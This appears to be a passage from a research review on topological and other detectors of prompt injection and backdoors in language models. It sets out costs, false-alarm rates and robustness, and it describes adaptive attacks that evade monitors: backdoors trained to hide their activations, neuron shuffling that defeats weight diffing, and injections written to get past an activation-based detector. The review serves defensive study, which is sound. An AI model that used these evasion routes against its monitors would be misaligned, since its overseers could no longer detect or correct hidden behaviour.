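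Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, adapted Ripser for GPUs. Their version, Ripser++, checks thousands of edges for apparent pairs at once, then reduces the few remaining columns on a CPU. It was 5.5 to 31 times as fast as Ripser on six datasets.

Computing the 0-bars requires none of this. The program sorts the distances and runs Kruskal's algorithm, which takes time roughly proportional to n². Zhang and colleagues note that no known method for loops is as fast. A monitor could therefore skip the triangles if it used only the mean death of the 0-bars, which was the most consistent sign of prompt injection in Fay and colleagues' study.

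### Shortcuts for points in few dimensions

Newer methods can handle much larger clouds, but mainly in low dimensions. *The Flood Complex* (Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues, 2025) computes barcodes for several million points in three dimensions. *Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) speeds up the calculation for low-dimensional clouds by considering only simplices in the Delaunay triangulation, which connects neighbouring points.

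This wouldn't help with groups of 4,096 prompts that have 4,096 activations each. With so many dimensions, the Delaunay triangulation is normally a single simplex that contains every possible triangle, so there is nothing to discard. But it could help with Fay and colleagues' neuron-level method, which represents each prompt by 4,096 points in the plane, because the Delaunay triangulation of those points has at most 8,187 triangles. The resulting barcodes only approximate the usual ones, so a user would have to check that they still separate attacks from normal prompts.

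*Topological Steering* (2026) describes a more common approach, which is to compress the activations first, for example with principal component analysis, and ignore holes above a chosen dimension. Compression makes the distances faster to compute and may remove noise, but it doesn't change the number of possible triangles, which depends only on the number of points.

### Measured costs and smaller groups

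Fay and colleagues ran Ripser++ on a computer with four A100 GPUs. Computing a barcode for a group of 4,096 prompts took 36.8 seconds on average and used about 2.1 GB of GPU memory, with little difference between layers. Each GPU computed two barcodes at a time, so the 128 barcodes for one layer took about 10 minutes. Five layers of one model took about 50 minutes, and all six models took about five hours.

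Groups this large may not be necessary. In an ablation on Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues varied both the number of groups and the number of prompts in each. Thirty groups of 100 prompts of each kind were enough for perfect classification at layers 16 and 32, but layer 1 needed more data. At layer 16, the barcodes of clean and poisoned groups moved farther apart as the groups grew, but this improvement had nearly leveled off by 1,000 prompts.

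A group of 100 has about 71,000 times fewer possible triangles than a group of 4,096, so finding loops takes negligible computation. A monitor would also need only 100 prompts to produce a result. However, each of these groups was still either entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

A linear probe takes far less computation than even this. It multiplies each of a token's activations by a stored weight and adds the results, which takes 4,096 multiplications for a vector of 4,096 activations. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the model's computation. For a group of 4,096 prompts, the pairwise distances alone take about 2,000 times as many multiplications as running the probe once on each prompt. The probe also gives a score without waiting for a group to fill up.

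### One abnormal prompt in a large group

Suppose the finite 0-bars for a group of 1,000 normal prompts end at 50 on average. An attacker replaces one prompt with a triggered one, which moves the end of one bar from 50 to 80. There are 999 finite 0-bars, so the mean rises by 30/999, or about 0.03.

Ordinary variation would hide this change. In a small set of clean prompts at layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues found a mean 0-bar death of about 55 and a standard deviation of 21. If the bars in the example varied as much and were independent, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.66, or 22 times the change. Moving the mean by two standard errors would take about 44 abnormal prompts, each with a bar of 80.

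Even 44 triggered prompts might not raise the mean if they resembled one another. For example, they might form a tight cluster in which neighbours are 10 apart and the nearest normal prompt is 80 away. One bar would then end at 80 and the other 43 at 10, lowering the mean by about 1.7. A detector designed for attacks that spread the cloud out would miss this, or classify the traffic as unusually normal.

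The longest bar is more sensitive to a single abnormal prompt. If all the normal bars were shorter than 70, a bar of 80 would stand out in a group of any size. But with a standard deviation of 21, dozens of normal bars might be longer than 80, and the triggered prompt would go unnoticed.

When the longest bar detects an abnormal prompt, a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest neighbour, works equally well. An isolated prompt joins the rest of the cloud at exactly that distance, so the bar's length and the distance are both 80. Unlike the barcode, the nearest-neighbour distance also shows which prompt is responsible. If triggered prompts form a tight cluster, the defender can instead measure each prompt's distance to a stored set of clean prompts, so that the triggered ones don't count as one another's neighbours.

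### What false alarms cost

Checking prompts one at a time avoids dilution but requires many more decisions. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 100 contain a trigger. Pollano and colleagues' best topological result for single texts in their pre-trained model was a 91% detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, for film reviews among news articles. At those rates, the monitor would catch 91 triggered prompts and flag about 500,000 normal ones, so about one alarm in 5,500 would be real.

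In general, if a share π of prompts contain a trigger, the detection rate is t and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table shows how this changes with the false alarm rate, if the detection rate stays at 91% and each alarm takes one minute to review.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
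| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 8,300 hours |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 110 | 170 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 3 hours |

For one alarm in ten to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 normal prompts. Two or three people could then review all the alarms. These figures are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally also lower the detection rate.

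No topological study seems to have measured a false alarm rate this low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent normal cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.008% would therefore take about 37,000 normal prompts without a false alarm. Pollano and colleagues used a test set of 1,000 texts, so each false alarm changes the measured rate by at least 0.1 percentage points. Lacombe and colleagues report a 0% error rate on molecules, but their two datasets contain only a few hundred molecules each.

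Fay and colleagues' perfect scores on groups are even weaker evidence about rare errors, because the test set contained about 19 clean groups at each layer. Even if these groups had been independent, which they weren't, an underlying false alarm rate of nearly 15% would be compatible with no errors.

Existing data could support a better test of single prompts. If half of the 62,000 examples behind Fay and colleagues' study are clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean examples would have a false alarm rate of at most about 0.01%. The researchers would have to choose the threshold on separate data, and the result would apply only to similar prompts.

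### An audit before release

An audit makes one decision about each model, so it can take hours or even days. Fifty minutes on four GPUs is trivial compared with the compute needed to train a large model, and dividing the points into smaller groups reduces it further. Malhotra and colleagues did all their work, including the fine-tuning, on one Apple workstation. For each checkpoint, their procedure computes 960 barcodes (64 groups, five layers and three kinds of prompt), each from 160 points. Together, the 960 sets of points have about 643 million possible triangles, roughly one eighteenth as many as a single cloud of 4,096 points.

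An audit can also tolerate more false alarms. A company that checked 20 clean models a year with a 5% false alarm rate would have to investigate an average of one a year. The investigation might take weeks, but it could uncover a natural trojan worth fixing.

The obstacle to topological audits is a lack of evidence that they would find anything in a large language model. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, and any difference from an earlier version's barcodes could come from harmless fine-tuning. The audits take little enough computation to try alongside other methods, but a normal barcode is not a good reason to trust a model.

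### Periodic checks of batches

At 10 million prompts a day, a group of 4,096 prompts fills every 35 seconds. One GPU can compute two barcodes in about 37 seconds, so it could keep up with the traffic at one layer, and four GPUs could handle five layers. Groups of 100 prompts would require less computation.

The false alarms would be harder to manage. A day's traffic contains about 2,440 groups of 4,096 prompts, so a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 24 normal groups. A reviewer would have to search all of their roughly 100,000 prompts, because a barcode doesn't show which prompts caused the alarm. Smaller groups wouldn't reduce this number. At the same rate, groups of 100 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, which is still about 100,000 prompts.

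Most of the affected groups of 4,096 would also contain only one of the 100 triggered prompts, too few to change the average. Grouping prompts by user account might help, because an attacker who sent 100 triggered prompts from one account would produce a group like those in Fay and colleagues' ablation. But one user's normal prompts are often about similar subjects, so their barcodes could differ from those of mixed traffic. The defender would need a separate baseline for such groups, and no one appears to have tested this.

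The results so far support using batch checks to detect large shifts, such as a sudden flood of similar attacks, a new kind of customer or a fault in the system that supplies the prompts. A defender could detect many of these shifts with much less computation by using the average activation or the average distance between prompts.

### A check on every prompt or agent step

A monitor that can block a harmful answer has to finish its check before the user receives the answer or an AI agent takes its next action. Some topological methods are fast enough for this on short texts. *TIPS* (2026) reduces the number of dimensions, then computes a separate barcode for each question, with the question's tokens as the points. A 200-token question has only about 1.3 million possible triangles.

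Agents often work with much longer contexts. A context of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion token pairs, and storing their distances at 4 bytes each would take 20 GB for a single layer. The monitor would have to sample the tokens or use only recent ones, and could miss a trigger near the beginning of the context.

The size of Fay and colleagues' neuron-level barcodes doesn't depend on prompt length, but each barcode involves 4,096 points. If each took as long to compute as the barcodes for groups of prompts, checking 10 million prompts a day at one pair of layers would require more than 500 computers with four GPUs each. A method designed for points in the plane could require far less computation.

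Topological Uncertainty uses only spanning trees, and Lacombe and colleagues note that the time to compute one grows slightly faster than the number of connections. This takes little time for their small networks. But two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons have 16.8 million connections between them, and the method multiplies each weight by an activation before it builds the tree. The network already does the same multiplications to produce its answer, and building the tree is extra work, so applying the method to every token at every layer would probably take more computation than running the model.

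Agents also make the requirements for false alarms stricter, because one task can involve hundreds of steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N normal steps is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

A false alarm rate of 5% per step would almost certainly interrupt a normal task of 200 steps. A rate of 0.1% would still interrupt about 18% of such tasks, and a rate of 0.008% about 1.6%. Better software might make a topological monitor for single prompts fast enough, but the published error rates are far too high to let it stop an agent automatically.

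## Robustness to noise, benign change and adaptive attackers

Most of these error rates come from tests in which conditions stayed the same between calibration and use. In practice, activations vary from sample to sample, users bring new topics and languages, developers update the model, and an attacker may know about the monitor. A detector can be robust to one of these and fail on another, so each needs its own test.

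### One stray point

By the stability theorem, small errors in the distances can change a barcode only slightly. *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (Chazal, Fasy and colleagues, 2014) gives a version for point clouds, which implies that if every point in each of two clouds is within ε of some point in the other, their barcodes differ by at most 2ε. Rounding errors and small random variations in the activations are therefore not a serious problem.

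A single stray point can erase a loop. Suppose we add a point at the centre of the unit square, about 0.707 from each corner. The centre connects to all four corners at that scale. When the sides enter at 1, each immediately forms a filled triangle with the centre, so the square's only loop is filled as soon as it closes. The finite 0-bars also change, from three of length 1 to four of length 0.707.

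This doesn't contradict the theorem. The new point is 0.707 from its nearest neighbour, so the theorem allows the barcode to move by up to 1.414, and losing the loop counts as a move of only 0.207. The limit depends on the stray point's distance from its nearest neighbour, and it would be the same in a cloud of thousands of points.

In a large cloud, one point usually does less damage. If thousands of points lie around a circle of radius 1, their loop lasts from a distance of nearly 0 to about 1.73. An added point at the centre connects to all of them at distance 1 and fills the circle with triangles, so the loop still appears, but its lifetime is about 42% shorter.

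Stray points can also create loops. *Intrinsic persistent homology via density-based metric learning* (2020) describes adding 10 outliers to 1,500 points sampled from a knotted curve, which has one loop. The barcode computed from distances based on each point's nearest neighbours showed four prominent loops. A distance that makes paths through sparse regions longer gave the correct number.

Detectors that use neurons as points avoid this problem because a network has a fixed number of neurons. Detectors that use attention graphs do not, because an extra word adds a point and changes the attention weights between the other tokens.

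### What the remedies cost

One way to limit the effect of stray points is to draw many small groups of points, compute a barcode for each and average the results. Chazal and colleagues convert each barcode into a curve called a persistence landscape and average the curves. One stray prompt among 10,000 appears in only about 1% of groups of 100, so it barely affects the average.

This protection weakens as the groups grow. In the simplest version of the guarantee, the average landscape changes by at most m times the average distance the data moved, where m is the group size. If one of 10,000 prompts moves by 50, the average distance is 0.005, so the limit is 0.5 for groups of 100 and about 20 for groups of 4,096. Fay and colleagues cite this work in support of their own sampling, but they classify each group's barcode separately, so their method does not benefit from averaging.

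Small samples of points can also miss features. Stolz (2021), in *Outlier-robust subsampling techniques for persistent homology*, notes that random selection favours dense regions. The usual alternative repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen, which makes it very sensitive to noise.

Another remedy gives less weight to isolated points. *DTM-based Filtrations* (2018) delays the entry of points that are far from their neighbours. In one version, each point's delay is its typical distance from its nearest neighbours, and an edge joins two points once the scale reaches the distance between them plus both delays. For the circle, the centre has a delay of about 1 and the other points have almost none. The centre therefore connects at 2 instead of 1, after the loop has filled in on its own. The method can't preserve the square's loop, because the centre is no more isolated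 than the corners.

The user must choose how many neighbours to count, and a cluster larger than that number is no longer isolated. Other methods require a fixed scale or density threshold. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) notes that a fixed scale cannot separate small features from large ones, and a fixed density threshold cannot separate features of dense regions from those of sparse ones. According to Bendich and colleagues, a slightly different density threshold could also give a qualitatively different diagram.

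Varying scale and density together avoids the need to choose. In *Stability of 2-Parameter Persistent Homology*, Blumberg and Lesnick (2020) prove that several such constructions remain stable when someone adds or removes outliers. Their guarantee is weaker for constructions that measure density by counting neighbours, but one of these, degree-Rips, is the easiest to compute from distances alone, according to *The Degree-Rips Complexes of an Annulus with Outliers* (2022). Two-parameter persistence also generally has no complete equivalent of a barcode, so a detector would need different summaries.

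Some methods are designed to withstand deliberate tampering. In *Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022), an adversary who may alter 10% of an image turns a handwritten 6 into an 8. The method splits the points into 221 blocks, measures the distance to each block and takes the median. Up to 110 bad points can spoil at most 110 blocks, so most blocks remain clean. The barcode recovered the main features of the original 6. But the user must choose the number of blocks based on an assumed limit on the tampering, and a defender would rarely know that limit.

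These remedies all work by ignoring a few unusual points, which is a problem for a monitor because a triggered prompt in a batch of normal traffic is such a point. Making the barcode less sensitive to harmless outliers will usually make it less sensitive to rare attacks too.

### Harmless changes in prompts and models

Prompt length is probably the most common confound. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a model's activations for maths problems and factual questions. In the original data, the number of tokens alone predicted the category very well. Matching the prompts strictly for length left only 20 examples, so writing prompts of matching length from the start is better.

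*Rift* (2026) controls for prompt length when comparing how many directions a model's activations spread over when the model answers honestly and when its prompt tells it to lie. Without this control, the measure was 1.49 times as high for lying. Adding neutral filler to the shorter, honest prompts reduced the ratio to 1.33, so length explained about a third of the excess. The measure was still higher for lying in all 20 pairs. However, the lying prompts contained role-play instructions, so a harmless role-play of the same length would have been a stricter control than repeated filler.

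One can also remove the effect of length statistically. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a classifier that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.81 at recognising texts with specious methodology. Removing the activation direction that tracked length lowered the main classifier's AUROC on new subjects from 0.92 to 0.79. A barcode has no such direction, but one could predict each barcode statistic from prompt length, subtract the prediction, and give the detector only the residual.

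A prompt's topic and a model's training also affect the geometry of hidden states. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how tree-like the distances between a prompt's tokens are in ten models. Like persistent homology, their measure depends only on distances. In the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median score was 0.549 for maths problems and 0.676 for programming tasks, where lower means more tree-like. In a version of the model specialised for code, the order reversed, with 0.474 for maths and 0.438 for programming. Instruction tuning lowered the scores on all four datasets. The differences between topics remained when Yang and colleagues compared prompts of similar length.

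The published scores are well above 0.293, the highest value the formula can give for straight-line distances, so the software must have calculated something slightly different. For four points, the formula takes each of the three ways of splitting them into two pairs and adds the distances within the two pairs. It then halves the difference between the two largest sums and divides by the largest distance. The unit square reaches the maximum, with (2.828 − 2)/2 ÷ 1.414 = 0.293. The published scores still suggest that an ordinary update can change which topics look unusual, as do the barcode changes that Malhotra and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning.

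Detectors that don't use topology have this problem too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that classifiers trained on the activations of short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. Better designs handled long prompts, but the classifiers also needed varied training data to work reliably under other changes.

Language and format are further possible confounds. The same question may take more tokens in Welsh than in English, and a chat template adds tokens to every prompt. None of the topological studies above seems to report false-alarm rates by language. An overall rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10.5% on Welsh prompts, if they made up 5% of the total and the rate on the others was 0.5%.

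### What a proper control would look like

As controls for their local dispersion ratio, Fay and colleagues compared random halves of the clean prompts with each other, and did the same for the poisoned prompts. They found almost no difference in either case. This rules out ordinary sampling variation, but it doesn't show that two different kinds of clean prompt would have similar ratios, because both halves contained the same mixture of lengths and topics.

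Fay and colleagues also divided a pool of clean and poisoned prompts into two random, balanced groups. These groups should not differ either, but the researchers report systematic differences and interpret them as evidence of a real effect. If the split was really random, the differences would suggest a problem with the procedure.

For prompt injection, the harmless second tasks added to clean prompts should match the harmful ones in length, position and style. The test set should also include topics, formats and languages that were absent from the calibration data.

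For a backdoor, one would give both the backdoored model and a clean counterpart inputs containing either the trigger or a harmless phrase of the same length. Suppose that replacing the harmless phrase with the trigger raises the mean 0-bar death from 50 to 52 in the clean model and from 51 to 58 in the backdoored one. The trigger adds 2 even without a backdoor, so only the remaining 5 of the backdoored model's increase of 7 is evidence of the backdoor. This design combines the two controls missing from the password experiment. The clean counterpart should have had similar but harmless fine-tuning, or the comparison would mix the effects of the backdoor with those of training.

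### Why a barcode offers no special protection

Unlike noise or benign change, an adaptive attacker can deliberately search for activations that produce both the desired behaviour and a normal barcode. Many different activations can produce a normal barcode, which gives the attacker many options.

For example, 100 prompts have 4,950 pairwise distances. With 4,096 activations per prompt, these distances can vary independently, at least by small amounts. Apart from births at 0, each endpoint of a bar equals one of these distances. A barcode with 99 finite 0-bars and 150 loops therefore fixes at most 99 + 300 = 399 of them, leaving at least 4,551 independent ways to change the cloud's shape slightly without changing its barcode. This agrees with the general lower bound that Beers and colleagues prove. A detector that uses only a few summary statistics allows even more independent changes.

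Their result that a barcode can determine a point cloud applies only when the cloud has at least two more points than dimensions. With 4,096 activations per prompt, that means at least 4,098 prompts, so even Fay and colleagues' groups are slightly too small.

This freedom doesn't guarantee that an attacker can evade the detector, because the attacker can change the activations only through the prompt or the training, and the attack must still work. Other detectors also discard information, such as a linear classifier, which ignores every direction except one. Still, describing shape doesn't in itself make a detector harder to evade.

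Barcodes are differentiable for almost all point clouds. Each end of a bar is the distance between two points, so one can calculate how moving those points slightly changes the bar. Hu and colleagues used this property to search for compact triggers, but attackers can use it too. *Topo-ADV* (2026) includes persistent homology in the objective of an attack on 3D shape classifiers.

*A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (2019) reports an attack on classifiers of handwritten digits that aimed to change each answer to a randomly chosen one. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 images against ordinary networks but on only 25.2% against a classifier using topological features. However, that classifier was right only 80% to 85% of the time on normal images. The attack was also simple, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

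Attackers who train against a detector of a network's internal activity have often evaded it. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the monitors that Google deployed for Gemini, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. There is no obvious reason to expect barcodes to resist such attacks better.

### TED before and after its repair

The best evidence on adaptive backdoors concerns TED, which tracks how an image's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. *TED-LaST*, by the same team, tests TED against attacks that poison the training data so that triggered images look more normal inside the network. It also proposes a repair.

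TED learns what is normal from clean images of all classes together. If some classes vary a lot, the range of normal behaviour becomes broad enough to include a triggered image. For example, a triggered image might have ranks of 12, 8, 3 and 1 over four layers, which might be normal for some class but not for the one the network predicts.

TED-LaST therefore trains a separate outlier detector for each predicted class. It also multiplies the rank at each layer by a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher where images of that class form a clearer cluster. The separate detectors seem to matter, because in an ablation, adding clean images from one unrelated class caused the largest drop in AUROC, and further classes lowered it more gradually.

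The table below shows detection rates for two published attacks on small image classifiers. The paper gives precision P, the share of alarms that are real, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. The detection rate is therefore P × F1 / (2P − F1). For TED's first result, this is 0.876 × 0.694 / (1.752 − 0.694) ≈ 0.57.

| Dataset and attack | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
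| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 70% | 91% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 96% | 97% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 45% | 99.9% |

Both methods had a target false alarm rate of 5%, and the precision figures imply actual rates of about 4% to 8%. TED's weakness depends on the attack and the data, since Adap-Blend hardly affected TED on traffic signs. Even when weakened, TED did far better on CIFAR-10 than STRIP, which detected fewer than 5% of triggered images under either attack.

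The team also designed stronger attacks in which one trigger can lead to several wrong answers. Against the hardest of these on CIFAR-10, TED caught 44% of triggered images and TED-LaST caught 80%. That is a substantial improvement, but the 20% that TED-LaST missed may be enough for an attacker.

None of these attacks was designed to evade TED-LaST. The results show that it copes with known ways of hiding a backdoor from earlier detectors, but not whether it would cope with an attacker who knows about its separate class detectors and layer weights. TED-LaST also had 200 clean images per class and, like TED, needs a predicted class.

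### Injections written to evade another detector

Fay and colleagues carried out the closest test on a language model. They used prompt injections from LLMail-Inject, a dataset from a public competition in which contestants tried to get past several defences. One of these defences was TaskTracker, which detects injections from a model's activations, and some contestants wrote their attacks specifically to evade it.

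The dataset had no matching clean prompts, so Fay and colleagues generated 100 with another language model and checked them by hand. They then computed barcodes from the activations at layer 16 of Mistral 7B.

| | Clean prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 0-bars | 64 | 50 |
| Mean 0-bar death | 55.43 | 51.73 |
| Median 0-bar death | 56.07 | 58.85 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median loop birth | 69.36 | 84.92 |
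| Median loop death | 71.59 | 86.20 |

Fay and colleagues conclude that topological compression persists under adaptive attack. The number of loops fell from 12 to 4, but the 0-bar counts show that the clouds also differed in size, and a smaller cloud normally has fewer loops. If both clouds had the same expected number of loops per point, 16 loops would split at least this unevenly in the same direction about one time in ten. This estimate is rough because loops in the same cloud are not independent. The paper doesn't explain why 100 clean prompts gave only 64 0-bars.

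The other statistics only partly match the signature. The mean 0-bar death, which rose under attack in all six models in the main study, fell here. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attacks that lie very close together, and prefer the median, which rose. That is reasonable, but their main classifier relied heavily on the mean, so it might have scored these attacks as unusually clean. The loops don't seem to last longer under attack either. The gap between median birth and median death is 2.23 for clean prompts and 1.28 for attacks, although this gap isn't the same as the median length.

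The clean prompts came from a language model and the attacks from human contestants, so differences in style or length could also have affected the barcodes. The reported results include no detection rate or false alarm rate.

The contestants also had no reason to avoid changing the barcode, since none of the defences used it. The test therefore shows at most that evading one activation-based detector doesn't automatically restore a normal barcode. A better test of adaptive attacks would let attackers see the topological detector's score and revise their attacks, then measure how many working attacks the detector caught at a fixed false alarm rate. No one appears to have published such a test for a language model.

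## Comparison with other detectors of concealed behaviour

Using barcodes on a language model makes sense only if they have some advantage over the alternatives. Linear classifiers were a standard of comparison in Fay and colleagues' study, as trigger inversion was in TrojAI. Researchers also published several detectors for language models in 2026, and the four below rely on quite different assumptions.

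### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning requires a public model that the defender trusts, preferably one related to the suspect. The defender runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect, then fine-tunes the trusted model until it produces nearly the same activations at every layer. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The defender then runs new prompts through both models and looks for those on which they still differ. One of the two scores for a prompt x is

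s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_r(x), h_s(x))),

where h_r and h_s are the two models' activations for the last token of the prompt and the sum runs over the layers. If the cosines at two layers are 0.99 and 0.97, for example, the score is 0.04.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, so the researchers also scored 518 groups of ten everyday prompts. Another language model wrote these without being told about the backdoors, though the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to a trigger.

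The Harry Potter backdoor activates only when a prompt talks obsessively about the books. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter don't activate it, but they scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, which is a strong clue. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise don't activate it either, and scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average group. This is a weaker clue, because one or two of 518 normally distributed groups would score that high by chance.

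This spillover requires a trigger with a meaning. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, so a defender would not find it through everyday text.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor then worked on only 48% of the prompts that should activate it, and was activated by 8% of those that shouldn't. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a backdoor that works about half the time could still do a lot of damage, and they tested this attack on only one model.

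### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, look for traces shared by many backdoors. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any input. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the list has about 65,000 entries. They give the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its clean base, and record the ten features that differ most, on average, between the two models.

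They first did this for three backdoors: one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, a password lock, and one that makes the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of them. Chance can't explain this, since two random lists of ten from 65,000 features would almost never share even one. Fine-tuning itself might explain part of the overlap, because only the backdoored models had been fine-tuned. A base model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers would be a better comparison.

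Changing the features directly gives stronger evidence. A fourth backdoor, which makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, had not been used to choose the features, yet suppressing one of them reduced its success by 96%. Strengthening any of four features unlocked the password-locked model on 83% to 100% of prompts that lacked the password. This could be very useful to an evaluator who suspects sandbagging, although Mahmoud and colleagues had used this same model to find the features.

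Detection worked less well. A classifier trained on ten features from the first backdoor and applied unchanged to the others had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. If the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, even a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch only about a third of triggered prompts at a 5% false alarm rate. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would need labelled triggered prompts to identify it.

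The features also transferred poorly to a backdoor that the researchers wrote directly into the weights. The method therefore needs a clean base model, a ready-made autoencoder and at least one known backdoor that resembles the unknown one.

### Checking whether trusted examples explain an answer

Most detectors of abnormal inputs examine activations, but an attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how its errors change. If the model processes two inputs with the same internal mechanism, a change that makes it worse on one should usually make it worse on the other.

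The defender needs a set of trusted examples and follows these steps:

1. Draw many slightly different versions of the model, with weights close to the original ones.
2. For each version, record the loss on every trusted example, which measures how badly that version predicts the correct answer.
3. Record the loss on the new input in the same way, using the original model's own answer as the correct one.
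4. Average the correlations between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples. A low average is a sign of an abnormal mechanism.

Suppose three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted example. These losses have a correlation of 1 with those on an ordinary input (1.0, 1.2 and 1.4) and a correlation of 0 with those on a triggered input (0.5, 0.9 and 0.5).

There is a theoretical reason to expect this difference. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is roughly

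∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′),

where each gradient ∇ℓ shows how the loss responds to each weight, and Σ describes the random changes. A backdoor must not harm normal performance, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal inputs. If normal and triggered inputs depended on completely separate combinations, the covariance would be zero. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is only partial in practice.

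They tested the method on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their baselines was TED, which uses the ranks of neighbours rather than persistent homology. This is the closest to a direct comparison between a topological detector and one of the new methods on language models. The table shows the AUROC for single prompts.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
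|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the third row, the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. TED did better than the Mahalanobis distance both there and against the model trained to hide its activations, so neighbour ranks may contain information that distances to the average don't. But functional attribution did better than both methods in every row.

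The hidden model was trained to make triggered and normal activations hard to separate, but not to make its losses correlate. The perfect score on this model therefore doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker who trained a model to evade it. An AUROC of 0.98 is also weak evidence of whether a monitor could reach the very low false alarm rate that a large service needs.

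Keenan and colleagues' method needs gradient calculations and repeated passes through the model, whereas most activation detectors need a single pass. They suggest screening prompts first with an activation monitor that uses little compute, then running their method only on the prompts it flags. A barcode could be that first stage, but it would have to catch attacks that a linear probe misses, since the probe uses less compute.

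### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

When a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare several methods for doing this, called model diffing. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the few directions in which this change adds most strongly to the model's internal state, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. The translation uses a matrix that estimates how the model's remaining layers would transform the direction.

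They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each that was harder to detect. In 11 of these 12 cases, the method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in the top ten out of 72,558. For a backdoor that inserts facts about whales, the top word was "whale". In one of the 11 cases, however, the method ranked the relevant words just as high for a control model trained on the same prompts without a backdoor.

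Other methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for each type of comparison, after three attempts to hide the backdoor.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on normal prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Neurons shuffled and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
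| Only weights that read the internal state changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both kinds of comparison, since no single method resists every evasion. But an attacker could also combine evasions. Shuffling and rescaling the second version's neurons would leave its behaviour exactly unchanged, so the attacker could hide the backdoor from the weight comparison while keeping its poor ranks in the other two comparisons. A defender might be able to undo the shuffle by matching each neuron to its counterpart in the base model.

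Barcodes have an advantage here. Zheng and colleagues' barcodes depend only on the correlations between neurons, which stay the same when someone renumbers the neurons or multiplies their activations by positive constants, so this evasion would not affect them. However, no one has shown that barcodes can detect the backdoor in a model of this size.

The rankings are also less useful to an auditor than they first appear, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance to score the methods. An auditor would have to notice that "whale" was suspicious, and a legitimate model for marine biologists would probably produce a similar list. The backdoor data made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples, and a smaller share might leave a weaker trace.

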